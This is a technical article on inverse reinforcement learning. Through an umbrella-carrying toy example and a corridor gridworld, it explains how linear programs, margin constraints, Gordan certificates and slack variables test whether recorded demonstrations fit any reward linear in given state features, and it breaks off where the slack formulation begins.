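# Testing whether demonstrations fit any reward that is linear in given state features

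## Linear rewards, demonstrations and the two explanations of a bad fit

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to every situation, and the inferred one should be such that a person seeking a high total would behave roughly as the record shows. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and derives behaviour from it. Ng and Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and engineers have since used it to train robots and model drivers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give as the largest published real-world application a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

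Few methods search over every possible reward. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) describes the usual practice of assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so that the algorithm only has to find the weights. When this assumption is wrong, as it sometimes is, the fitted reward may predict the behaviour badly, which suggests using the quality of the fit to test the assumption. But people also make mistakes, forget things and hesitate, so a careless person will be hard to predict even if their reward is a weighted sum of the features.

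### The formal pieces

A Markov decision process is the standard model of someone who acts step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states 𝒮, a set of actions 𝒜, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R:

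(𝒮, 𝒜, P, p₀, γ, R)

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π]

In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions that lead to the highest attainable value. A demonstration is a recorded run of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the demonstrator is whoever produced it.

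A state feature φᵢ(s) is a number that one can compute from a state. In the driving example of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one feature records whether the car has just hit another car, and another whether it is in the middle lane. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the given features, with the same weights in every state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

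The feature expectation of a policy is the expected discounted total of each feature when someone follows that policy:

μᵢ(π) = E[φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + … | π]

Combining the last two formulas gives V(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π). So under a linear reward, the value depends on the policy only through its feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. They average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations and look for a policy whose feature expectations are close to these averages. Such a policy must do nearly as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, so they don't need to recover the weights.

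Abbeel and Ng ask only that the demonstrator is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. Many tests need something more definite. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "behavioural model" for an assumption about how a reward turns into choices, and they point out that no inference from behaviour to reward can do without one. A common behavioural model is the Boltzmann demonstrator:

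π(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and at large β it chooses almost perfectly. For any fixed positive β, mistakes that lose more expected reward are rarer.

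### Why designers write the feature list themselves

Abbeel and Ng could drive well, but they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They could easily list what matters (following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed), but they could not say how much each item should count against the others. If the features are hand-picked and the weights are learned, people only have to supply the list.

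The arrangement also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person showing a robot arm how to keep a cup away from a laptop. A robot that learns from raw positions and joint angles could infer something else from the same motion, for example that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. Ruling these out would take many varied demonstrations. If the robot starts with a short list of features that includes the distance to the laptop, it has far fewer rewards to choose from, and one or two demonstrations may be enough.

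The designer gives up rewards that depend on anything outside the feature list. Bobu and colleagues argue that for most real tasks nobody can write an exhaustive list in advance, and that a system with an incomplete one may misread the guidance it receives. They add that a finite list limits which rewards can be learned, however flexible the function on top of it is. If wind matters to the demonstrator and no feature carries any information about wind, a neural network over the remaining features can't account for it any better than a weighted sum can. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies the case where the true reward is linear in a full set of features but the learner has only some of them.

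A feature list can also contain every relevant quantity but lack the right combination of them. This fault is easier to repair than a missing quantity, because here more flexibility does help. Bobu and colleagues mention a 2010 method by Levine and others that builds logical conjunctions from simple features. Baimukashev and colleagues draw their candidate features from polynomials, which include products of the original variables.

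### Four people and an umbrella

Each morning a person sees the weather and either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Two features describe the day that follows: rain (1 or 0) and umbrella (1 or 0). A linear reward is therefore

R = w₁ × rain + w₂ × umbrella

and the choice has no influence on the weather, today's or tomorrow's. On a rainy day the person gets w₁ + w₂ with the umbrella and w₁ without it, a gap of w₂. On a dry day the person gets w₂ with it and 0 without it, which is again a gap of w₂. Future rewards are the same after either choice, so they cancel. The rain weight w₁ drops out as well: it makes wet days better or worse, but it gives no reason to carry anything. A linear reward gives the umbrella one weight whatever the weather, and a Boltzmann demonstrator with such a reward carries it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βw₂)) in rain and sunshine alike.

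Four people each keep a record over 100 rainy and 100 dry days.

| Data set | Who produced it | Umbrella, rainy days | Umbrella, dry days | β × value gap, rain | β × value gap, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Likes the umbrella in rain, dislikes it when dry | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| B | Always likes the umbrella, but errs | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| C | Values the umbrella only in rain | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 2.20 | 0 |
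| D | Chooses at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two columns, we treat the recorded rates as the demonstrator's true choice probabilities. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the logarithm of the ratio of days with the umbrella to days without it equals β times the value gap between carrying the umbrella and leaving it. A ratio of 80 to 20 gives ln 4, or about 1.39.

B's preference is linear, with a positive w₂. A's preference would need w₂ to be positive in rain and negative when dry. C's would need it to be positive in rain and zero when dry, because C values the conjunction of rain and umbrella, which neither feature expresses alone. No weighted sum of the given features equals the reward behind either A's or C's preference, so both are unrepresentable. Adding a third feature, rain × umbrella, with weight w₃, changes the gap to w₂ + w₃ on rainy days and w₂ on dry ones,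 which allows everyone's preference to fit. With β = 1, A's weights are w₂ = −1.39 and w₃ = 2.77, and C's are 0 and 2.20. A preference is therefore unrepresentable only relative to a list of features, and adding a feature can make it representable.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives an example of the same structure in robotics. A kitchen robot may pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. On the paper's account, the person's concern for safety stays constant while the heat changes how much distance matters, so distance has no single weight in a linear reward. The proposed method learns a "calibrated" version of each feature that already takes context into account, and a weighted sum of these versions can then express the preference. A designer could hardly have supplied the right versions in advance, because the study's 12 participants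 differed in how they wanted context to matter.

A preference may also depend on history. For example, someone may refuse to carry an umbrella two days in a row, or take one only after getting soaked the day before. No reward computed only from today's weather and umbrella choice, whether linear or not, can represent these preferences. The designer would have to add yesterday's weather and umbrella choice to the state.

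Abbeel and Ng bound the harm done by assuming the wrong class of rewards. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, their method does worse than the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover. This is reassuring when the leftover is small, but for A it is not small. Suppose it rains on half of all days. The average day in both A's and D's records then has 0.5 of rain and 0.5 of umbrella, so both people have feature expectations of 0.5/(1 − γ) for each feature. A method that only matches feature expectations cannot distinguish A, who is the most sensitive to the weather, from D, who chooses at random, and it may return a policy for A that carries the umbrella on a coin flip. If the umbrella is worth +1 to A in rain and −1 when dry, A's own habits give an average reward of 0.3 a day and the coin flip gives 0.

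### Unrepresentable preferences that leave no trace

Demonstrations can fit a linear reward well even when no linear reward can represent the preference behind them. Suppose that the only records of C come from rainy days. C carried the umbrella on 90 of 100, and a linear reward with βw₂ = 2.20 predicts exactly that. No test on these records can detect the error, because C's rainy days are the same as B's. The error appears only in dry weather, when the fitted reward predicts the umbrella on 90 days in 100 and C takes it on 50. Partial records like this are normal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that observed trajectories typically cover only part of the state space.

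Demonstrations that cover every state can also fail to show that the reward is not linear. Suppose a fifth person values carrying the umbrella at 3 in rain and 1 when dry, and never errs. This person carries it every day. Any positive w₂ explains the whole record, even though the reward is not linear, because perfect choices show only which option is better, not by how much. If the same person makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1, they carry the umbrella on about 95 per cent of rainy days and 73 per cent of dry days, which no single weight can produce. The errors show that the preference is stronger in rain, but too many errors hide this again. With β = 0, choices do not depend on the reward, so anyone produces a record like D's, including someone with A's strong views about umbrellas on dry days.

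So "the reward is unrepresentable" and "no linear reward explains the choices" are different claims. The first depends only on the reward and the feature list, while the second depends on which choices were recorded and what counts as an explanation.

### What a rejection rejects

Demonstrations record only the demonstrator's choices, not the reward or the errors, so a test needs some assumption about the errors to relate the choices to a reward.

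If we assume that the demonstrator never errs, all four data sets fail, including B's. B took the umbrella on 90 rainy days and left it on 10, and an error-free person does both only if both are equally good, so w₂ must be 0. Every policy then has the same value. Skalse and Abate call such a reward trivial, and it fits B's choices only because it would fit any choices. A trivial reward does not have to be zero. With w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0, for example, rain is rewarding but the umbrella still makes no difference. A linear program can search for nontrivial weights, and *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives a condition under which the all-zero reward is the only solution. Finding no nontrivial weights for B is not evidence against linearity, though, because B's reward is linear and B merely errs.

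If we allow Boltzmann errors with a single β for all days, B and D pass, but A and C fit badly when the model is fitted by likelihood. C's bad fit doesn't prove that its preference is unrepresentable, because a linear reward can account for the same record if the errors may depend on the weather. Suppose someone likes the umbrella equally in all weathers, but pays attention on rainy mornings and leaves the house without thinking on dry ones. With w₂ = 2.20, and β = 1 in rain and 0 when dry, we expect this person to take the umbrella on 90 of 100 rainy days and 50 of 100 dry days, which matches C's record.

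It is also unclear what should count as an error. Rawat and Rust show that researchers in two traditions arrived at closely related choice formulas but interpret the randomness differently. One early strand of inverse reinforcement learning treats it as a failure to optimise. Economists who study dynamic choice attribute it to things the person knew and the observer did not, such as a sore shoulder or the afternoon forecast. On the economists' reading, the person chose correctly every time and the features were incomplete, so some of what looks like demonstrator noise is preference.

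If a test permits every kind of error and every kind of reward, no behaviour can fail it. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which restates the observed choice probabilities, fits any behaviour perfectly. A test needs a model with fewer free numbers than the behaviour has. In the umbrella example, the behaviour has two, the carrying rate in rain and the carrying rate when dry, while a linear reward with one β has only the product βw₂. The test depends on this difference of one free number, and letting β vary with the weather removes the difference.

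A test can therefore tell us whether any weights w, combined with errors of the permitted kind, would make the recorded choices likely. If none would, the linear class and the error assumption cannot both be right, but the test does not show which is wrong, or whether both are. The error assumption is always somewhat suspect, since Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to hope for a model of human behaviour that is free of misspecification. With enough data, a sufficiently sensitive test might reject a correct linear reward only because the error assumption is wrong.

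## When no linear reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal

Suppose we know the demonstrator's whole policy and how every action changes the state, and we know that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. No real data set provides this much information, but this case is a good place to start because noise cannot be the reason if no linear reward fits. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same case and describes every reward for which a given policy is optimal. With a linear reward, the description becomes a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

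In this section, we replace each person's umbrella record with their majority policy, which is the action they took more often in each kind of weather. A's majority policy is to carry the umbrella in rain and leave it at home on dry days, and B's is to carry it every day. C and D have no majority action on dry days, so we mostly leave them aside.

### From optimality to inequalities in the weights

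Let π(s) be the action that the policy takes in state s, and let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from s onwards under that policy. Someone who takes action a once and then goes back to the policy can expect

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′

The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-time departure pays, in any state. If a departure did pay, the policy would obviously not be optimal. In the other direction, if none pays, then V satisfies Bellman's equation for the optimal value, so longer departures don't pay either. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a robot learning course, goes through the next step. The reward R(s) is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels, and so does the positive factor γ. This leaves

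Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and every other action a

These inequalities still contain V, which is a linear function of the unknown reward R. If we stack the values and rewards of all states into vectors and write P_π for the policy's transition probability matrix, then V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

Checking only single departures from the demonstrated policy keeps the list short. The Indian Institute of Science lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* express the condition as a comparison with every other policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than a million (4¹⁰) deterministic policies but only 30 pairs of a state and an unchosen action.

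Now let the reward be linear. Write ψ(s) for the feature expectations of the policy when it starts in state s. Then V(s) = w · ψ(s), where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and each inequality becomes

w · d(s, a) ≥ 0, where d(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ψ(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′)

The vector d(s, a) lists how much of each feature the person gains, now and later, by taking the chosen action instead of a. It does not depend on the weights, so a computer can calculate all these vectors first and then look for weights that satisfy every inequality.

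A five-cell corridor from *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* shows the calculation. From left to right, the cells have rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and at each step the person moves one cell left or right. The best policy is to go right as fast as possible and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. Suppose that the only feature given is 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere, and take γ = 0.9. Under the best policy, the discounted number of visits to the middle cell is 0.81 from cell 1, 0.9 from cell 2, 1 from cell 3, and 0 from cells 4 and 5. The person has a choice only in the three inner cells:

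- In cell 2, going right leads to a total of 1 and going left to 0.81, so 0.19w ≥ 0.
- In cell 3, going right leads to 0 and going left to 0.9, so −0.9w ≥ 0.
- In cell 4, going right leads to 0 and going left to 1, so −w ≥ 0.

The first inequality requires w ≥ 0 and the other two require w ≤ 0, so w = 0. To the left of the middle cell, the person moves toward it as though it were attractive, but after passing it they stay away. They actually do this because cells 4 and 5 are better, which the given features cannot express.

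### Why the program never fails as first written

In the corridor, the program did have a solution, w = 0. Zero weights turn every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so a designer who runs the program will never get an "infeasible" message, however badly the features fit.

Excluding zero weights is easy but not sufficient. If any other weights satisfy the inequalities, we can rescale them so that one weight is 1 or −1, so it is enough to run two programs for each feature, one with its weight fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at −1. But non-zero weights may also fail to explain the demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a separate reward for every state and action and require these rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward, under which every policy is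 optimal. They warn that a solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties.

Linear rewards have the same problem whenever some combination of the features is constant. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region. Every square lies in exactly one region, so giving all 64 features the same weight makes the reward constant, and these weights satisfy the linear program's constraints for any demonstrator.

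In the umbrella example, the choice changes only the umbrella feature, so for A's majority policy to be optimal, rainy days require w₂ ≥ 0 and dry days require −w₂ ≥ 0. The table shows the effect of changing the feature list. In its second row, A also wears a coat every day, and a third feature records the coat.

| Features given | Majority policy | Weights that pass | What they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
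| Rain, umbrella | B: carry every day | Umbrella at least 0, rain anything | Every choice, if the umbrella weight is positive |
| Rain, umbrella, coat | A, plus a coat every day | Umbrella 0, coat at least 0, rain anything | The coat, if its weight is positive; the umbrella is a tie |
| Rain, umbrella | A: carry only in rain | Umbrella 0, rain anything | Nothing; every choice is a tie |
| Umbrella | A: carry only in rain | Umbrella 0 | Nothing; only zero weights pass |

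A treats the umbrella the same way in all three lower rows. The results differ only because the list contains other features, whose weights can be non-zero. A missing feature therefore often shows up as a tie. When the person's choice depends on something outside the list, opposing inequalities force the relevant weight to zero but leave the weights on rain or coats free.

### Requiring a margin

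The usual repair is to demand that each chosen action is better by some fixed amount:

w · d(s, a) ≥ 1, for every state s and every unchosen action a

The number 1 is arbitrary. If some weights make every chosen action strictly better, even by 0.001, multiplying them by 1,000 satisfies the new inequalities. B passes with w₂ = 1. A has no solution, because it requires w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₂ ≥ 1, which add up to 0 ≥ 2. The lower three rows of the table all become infeasible. In this form the linear program can be infeasible, and if it is, no linear reward makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one.

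Another way is to keep the original inequalities, add up the differences between the chosen action and the others over all states, and maximise the total. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe this as Ng and Russell's approach. Multiplying a good reward by 10 would multiply the total by 10, so the program also needs a bound on the reward. A further penalty on large rewards favours simple solutions. If the largest attainable total is zero, no linear reward that satisfies the inequalities makes any demonstrated action strictly better than the alternatives. A positive total is harder to interpret because it can come from only some of the choices. In the second row of the table, the coat alone produces one, although the umbrella choices remain ties.

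The fixed margin errs in the opposite direction, rejecting some demonstrators whose rewards are linear. Someone who doesn't care about umbrellas has a linear reward with w₂ = 0, so any umbrella habit is optimal for them, including carrying one only in rain. A's majority policy therefore does not strictly prove that A's preference is unrepresentable, even with noise excluded. But indifference would not explain why A's umbrella use follows the weather.

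Ties also arise when two actions produce the same features. Suppose a second policy in the corridor is to go to the middle cell as fast as possible, then alternate between it and cell 4. This policy is optimal if the middle cell has a positive weight. But from the middle cell, moving left to cell 2 would bring the person back just as soon, so d(s, a) = 0 and the program's constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1. The policy passes if the designer drops such comparisons. However, the person may well have gone right because they prefer cell 4 to cell 2, and the dropped comparison was the only evidence of this preference. Listing these cases separately seems better than deleting them or counting them as failures.

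### A certificate of failure

When the margin program fails, there is always a short proof of it that one can check by hand. It comes from a theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873. For any finite list of vectors d₁, …, dₙ, exactly one of the following is true:

- Some weights w satisfy w · dᵢ > 0 for every i.
- Some multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and not all zero, satisfy λ₁d₁ + … + λₙdₙ = 0.

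Both cannot hold at once, because taking the dot product of the second equation with w would give λ₁(w · d₁) + … + λₙ(w · dₙ) = 0, but the left side has at least one positive term and no negative ones.

To see that one of them must hold, consider all weighted averages of the vectors and let p be the average closest to the origin. If p is the origin, the averaging weights are the multipliers we want. Otherwise, take w = p. Then every dᵢ satisfies p · dᵢ ≥ p · p > 0, because if p · dᵢ < p · p for some dᵢ, moving slightly from p towards that dᵢ would give an average closer to the origin.

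For A's majority policy, the two vectors are (0, 1) on rainy days and (0, −1) on dry days. Multipliers of 1 and 1 combine them to (0, 0), which is the full certificate. Over one rainy day and one dry day, A carries the umbrella only on the rainy day. If A carried it only on the dry day instead, the two days would still include one day of rain and one day with the umbrella. Every linear reward gives both plans the same total, so none can make A's choice strictly better on both days. In the corridor, multipliers of 1 for cell 2 and 0.19 for cell 4 give 0.19 − 0.19 = 0.

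A set of choices can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose a person chooses an umbrella over nothing one day, a coat over nothing another day, and nothing over both together on a third. With features for umbrella and coat, the three vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Any two of these choices fit some linear reward. For example, an umbrella weight of 1 and a coat weight of −2 explain the first and third. No linear reward fits all three, because the vectors add up to zero. The person dislikes having their hands full, and an extra feature for carrying both would capture that.

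Multipliers also show where the features are inadequate. If weights w satisfy the original inequalities, then every term λᵢ(w · dᵢ) is at least zero. The terms add up to zero, so each is zero, and every choice with a positive multiplier is a tie under w. When A wears a coat every day, a certificate can put positive multipliers on umbrella choices alone, so a designer who reads it knows to look for something that differs between those mornings. By Carathéodory's theorem, a result about weighted averages, a certificate for k features needs at most k + 1 choices with positive multipliers, however many states there are.

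The certificate does not show which feature is missing, though. A's two mornings differ in weather, but they may also differ in the day of the week or whether A had a meeting, and adding any of these in the right combination could remove the conflict.

### Separating hyperplanes

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* gives a related condition in Proposition 3.1. The setting has finitely many states and a fixed number of steps H, and the features describe state-action pairs. The proposition assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in the features, but the paper says the result also holds when only the reward is linear.

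For each step, one set contains the features of every action the demonstrator takes with positive probability in the states it can reach at that step, and a second set contains the features of the remaining actions in those states. A separating hyperplane is a flat boundary (a line when there are two features) with one set on each side, though points may lie on the boundary. According to the proposition, if none of the H pairs of sets has a separating hyperplane, the only linear reward that makes the demonstrator optimal is zero everywhere.

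The paper's appendix gives two examples, each with two states, two actions and a single step. The demonstrator takes the first action in both states. In the first example, the one feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The demonstrator's set is {1}, the other set is {0}, and any positive weight explains the behaviour. The second example changes only the feature, which is now 1 for the first action in one state and for the second action in the other. Both sets are then {0, 1}, so nothing separates them and only the zero reward explains the behaviour. This failure has the same structure as A's, with one state requiring a weight of at least zero and the other a weight of at most zero.

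Applied literally, however, the proposition gives wrong answers in other cases. An optimal action only has to be at least as good as the other actions in its own state, but the proof pools the features of all states and wrongly treats separating the pooled sets as an equivalent problem. Suppose there is one feature, and the demonstrator picks 0.3 over 0 in one state and 1 over 0.7 in another. A weight of 1 makes both choices strictly better. But the pooled sets are {0.3, 1} and {0, 0.7}, whose ranges overlap, so the proposition would leave only the zero reward. A's majority policy is another counterexample. The pooled sets {(1, 1), (0, 0)} and {(1, 0), (0, 1)} are the two pairs of opposite corners of a square, which no line separates, yet a reward that depends only on rain passes. Comparing features within each state, as the vectors d(s, a) do, avoids the problem.

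The paper also shows that a single action can change the result of an exact test. In one of its proofs, a single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, in every state. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, any weight of zero or more passes. If they take the second action in just one state, only a weight of zero passes, however many states there are. This is correct under the assumption that the demonstrator never errs, because even one contrary choice is then real evidence. But actual people make mistakes, and an exact test can't distinguish a single mistake from a missing feature, which is why feasibility tests for recorded data allow slack. The paper also concludes that recovering the exact set of rewards requires knowing the policy in almost every state.

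### The boundary of the attainable feature expectations

The test also has a geometric form. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, and the points for all policies make up the attainable set. A linear reward increases in one direction, so its optimal policies lie on the edge of the set, at the points furthest in that direction. If the demonstrator's point lies strictly inside the set, the set also contains points a short distance away in every direction, so for any non-zero weights some other policy does better.

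*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* uses this picture to study missing features. The learner is the algorithm that infers the reward. Its feature list is incomplete, so its region is a projection of the full one. In the paper's illustration, a rounded region is projected onto a horizontal line. Only the region's leftmost and rightmost points land on the ends of the line. Every other point on the edge, including policies that are optimal for other rewards, lands in the interior, where no non-zero weight can make it optimal.

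How much of the true reward the projection loses is measured by what the paper calls the teaching risk:

ρ = the largest value of w\* · v over all vectors v of length at most 1 that the projection sends to zero

Here w\* is the true weight vector, scaled to length 1. If the learner simply lacks one feature, ρ is the size of that feature's true weight. The paper proves that whenever ρ is above zero, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal for every nonzero reward the learner can express. The test would therefore detect any missing feature with a nonzero weight, however unimportant. A second theorem shows that when ρ is small, some reward in the learner's features makes the policy nearly optimal. Failing the exact test therefore doesn't show how much the missing feature matters.

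The first of these theorems assumes that the attainable set has an interior and a smooth boundary. A process with finitely many states and actions has an attainable set with flat sides and corners, and the conclusion can fail at a corner. Suppose two features can each take any value between 0 and 1 independently, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The optimal policy reaches the corner (1, 1). If the second feature is left out, this policy still has the maximum value of the first feature, so a positive weight on that feature makes the policy optimal and the test does not detect the omission.

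In the umbrella example, if half of all days are again rainy, dividing the feature expectations by 1/(1 − γ) gives a daily average for rain of 0.5 under every policy, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. The daily average for the umbrella ranges from 0 to 1. The attainable set is therefore a line segment in the plane, which has no interior, so "boundary" here has to mean the ends of the segment. B's policy is at one end. A's majority policy has an umbrella average of 0.5, halfway between never and always carrying. The only non-zero weights that make it optimal are those with w₂ = 0, which give every point on the segment the same value.

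Adding the feature rain × umbrella turns the segment into a parallelogram. Its corners, written as (umbrella, rain × umbrella), are (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). A's policy is the corner (0.5, 0.5), and a weight of −1 on umbrella and 2 on rain × umbrella makes it the only optimal policy. Without the new feature, this corner projects to the middle of the segment.

A policy can be on the boundary even when it reflects a preference that the features don't capture. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is the middle cell. A policy that alternates between the middle and cell 4 has the same feature expectation as one that alternates between the middle and cell 2, and both are optimal when the middle cell has a positive weight. Yet under the true reward, one has a positive value and the other a negative one. The boundary condition also ignores states that the demonstrator never reaches,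 since choices there do not affect feature expectations. The inequalities d(s, a) cover every state, so the two forms of the test can give different results because of choices in those unreached states.

### Why maximum-margin apprenticeship learning returns weights anyway

Abbeel and Ng also look for a margin, but their algorithm cannot be used as a test of the linear class without an extra check. It starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats these steps:

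1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, for which the demonstrator's value exceeds that of every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
2. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to the first step.

The first step resembles the margin program, with two differences. The length of w has an upper limit but no lower one, so zero weights are always allowed and the step always has a solution. Also, the demonstrator only has to do better than the policies found so far, and doesn't have to match the policy computed next, which is optimal for the same weights.

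In the feasibility test, a largest margin of zero means that no linear reward makes the choices strictly better. For Abbeel and Ng, by contrast, a small margin means that a mixture of the policies found so far has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, which is their goal. They prove that the algorithm always reaches this point after on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's feature expectations are attainable, as those of any actual policy are, but not that the demonstrator is optimal.

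We can run the algorithm by hand on the umbrella policies, using daily averages and starting from "never carry". For B, the first step gives weights of 0 for rain and 1 for the umbrella, with a margin of 1. The optimal policy for these weights is to carry every day, which is B's own policy, so the next margin is 0 and the algorithm stops. For A, the first step gives the same weights, and so the same optimal policy, with a margin of 0.5. A's averages are halfway between those of "never" and "always", so no weights can make A better than both. The next margin is therefore also 0, and the algorithm stops. Both runs took the same number of rounds, trained a policy on the same weights and ended with the same margin, although a linear reward explains B's choices but not A's.

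Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. In their driving experiment, one of them drove a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a similar style each time. For the driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was positive (0.234), which makes sense. The learned policy had a collision value of 0.133, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117. These figures show that the imitation succeeded, but not whether the demonstration was optimal for the weights found.

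Under the weights found for A, carrying every day earns 1 a day and A's policy earns 0.5, so A's policy is not optimal for those weights. For B, the two values are equal. But a gap under one set of weights does not rule out all other sets, so a designer who finds a gap still has to run the linear program with a required margin.

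## Feasibility tests that allow for error in the demonstrations

A designer rarely knows the demonstrator's policy and has only a list of recorded choices. The simplest way to run the linear program is to turn each choice into a constraint. B has a linear reward and carries the umbrella with probability 0.9 in any weather. Each day with the umbrella requires w₂ ≥ 1 and each day without it requires −w₂ ≥ 1, so the program is infeasible if the record contains both kinds of day. The chance that B carries the umbrella ten days running is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Collecting more data makes the test more likely to wrongly reject B's linear reward, with a probability of about 65 per cent after 10 days and almost 100 per cent after 200.

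We could instead allow a few contradictions between the record and the weights. The table shows the effect over 10 days, each rainy with probability one half. A record passes if at least one non-zero umbrella weight explains it with no more than the allowed number of contradictions.

| Contradictions allowed | B fails (false alarm) | C passes | A or D passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 3% | 0.2% |
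| 1 | 26% | 15% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 38% | 11% |
| 3 | 1% | 66% | 34% |

A and D share a column because both carry the umbrella on about half of all days. A carries it on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones, while D flips a coin, so their choices look the same in a count that ignores the weather.

Longer records separate B from the other three more clearly. With 200 days and 40 contradictions allowed, B nearly always passes and the others nearly always fail. But a limit of 40 assumes that nobody errs on more than a fifth of days. Someone with B's preference who errs on 30 per cent of days, whatever the weather, would contradict a positive umbrella weight about 60 times and fail, as C does.

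### Taking the majority first

Another remedy is to remove the errors before running the program. Suppose we watch B on five rainy days and five dry days and use only B's majority choice for each kind of weather as a constraint. B errs on three or more of five days with probability 0.0086. The program is infeasible when exactly one of the two majorities is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.0086 × 0.9914, or about 1.7 per cent.

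This assumes only that the better option is the demonstrator's most frequent choice in every state. A Boltzmann demonstrator satisfies this assumption for any positive β, even if β changes with the weather. A's two majorities conflict with probability 89 per cent. Less attention on dry days can't explain the conflict, because inattention would move A's dry-day rate towards 50 per cent, not down to 20.

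Taking the majority choice works poorly when a person is indifferent. On dry days C's majority is a coin flip, and so are both of D's, so each fails with probability 50 per cent however many days we record, as long as the number is odd. If we use a majority only when it is clear, C and D stop failing at random, but then C passes, because C's rainy days support a positive weight and C's dry days no longer count.

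The larger problem is that taking a majority requires repeated visits to the same state. If days came in 100 kinds instead of two, and we saw five of each, B's false-alarm probability would rise to 58 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take 13 days of each kind, or 1,300 in all. A car on a real road never returns to exactly the same state, so the designer would have to group similar states by deciding which differences between them matter. The test is meant to detect mistakes in that same decision.

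Even if the demonstrator never errs, the designer has to visit many states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* studies algorithms that estimate the whole set of linear rewards under which the expert is optimal, to a given accuracy and with high probability. Its Theorem 3.2 shows that any such algorithm needs a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states, even when the expert is deterministic and the algorithm can query the expert's action in any state. As in the exact test, one contrary action in an unseen state can change the result.

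However, the theorem is about recovering the set, which is harder than refuting the linear class. Two conflicting states can be enough to refute the class. The number of states matters when the demonstrations pass the test, because a pass covers only the states the designer has seen.

### Slack

A linear program can handle contradictions without majorities if we attach a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 to each recorded choice and minimise the total:

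minimise ξ₁ + … + ξₙ subject to w · dᵢ ≥ −ξᵢ for every choice i

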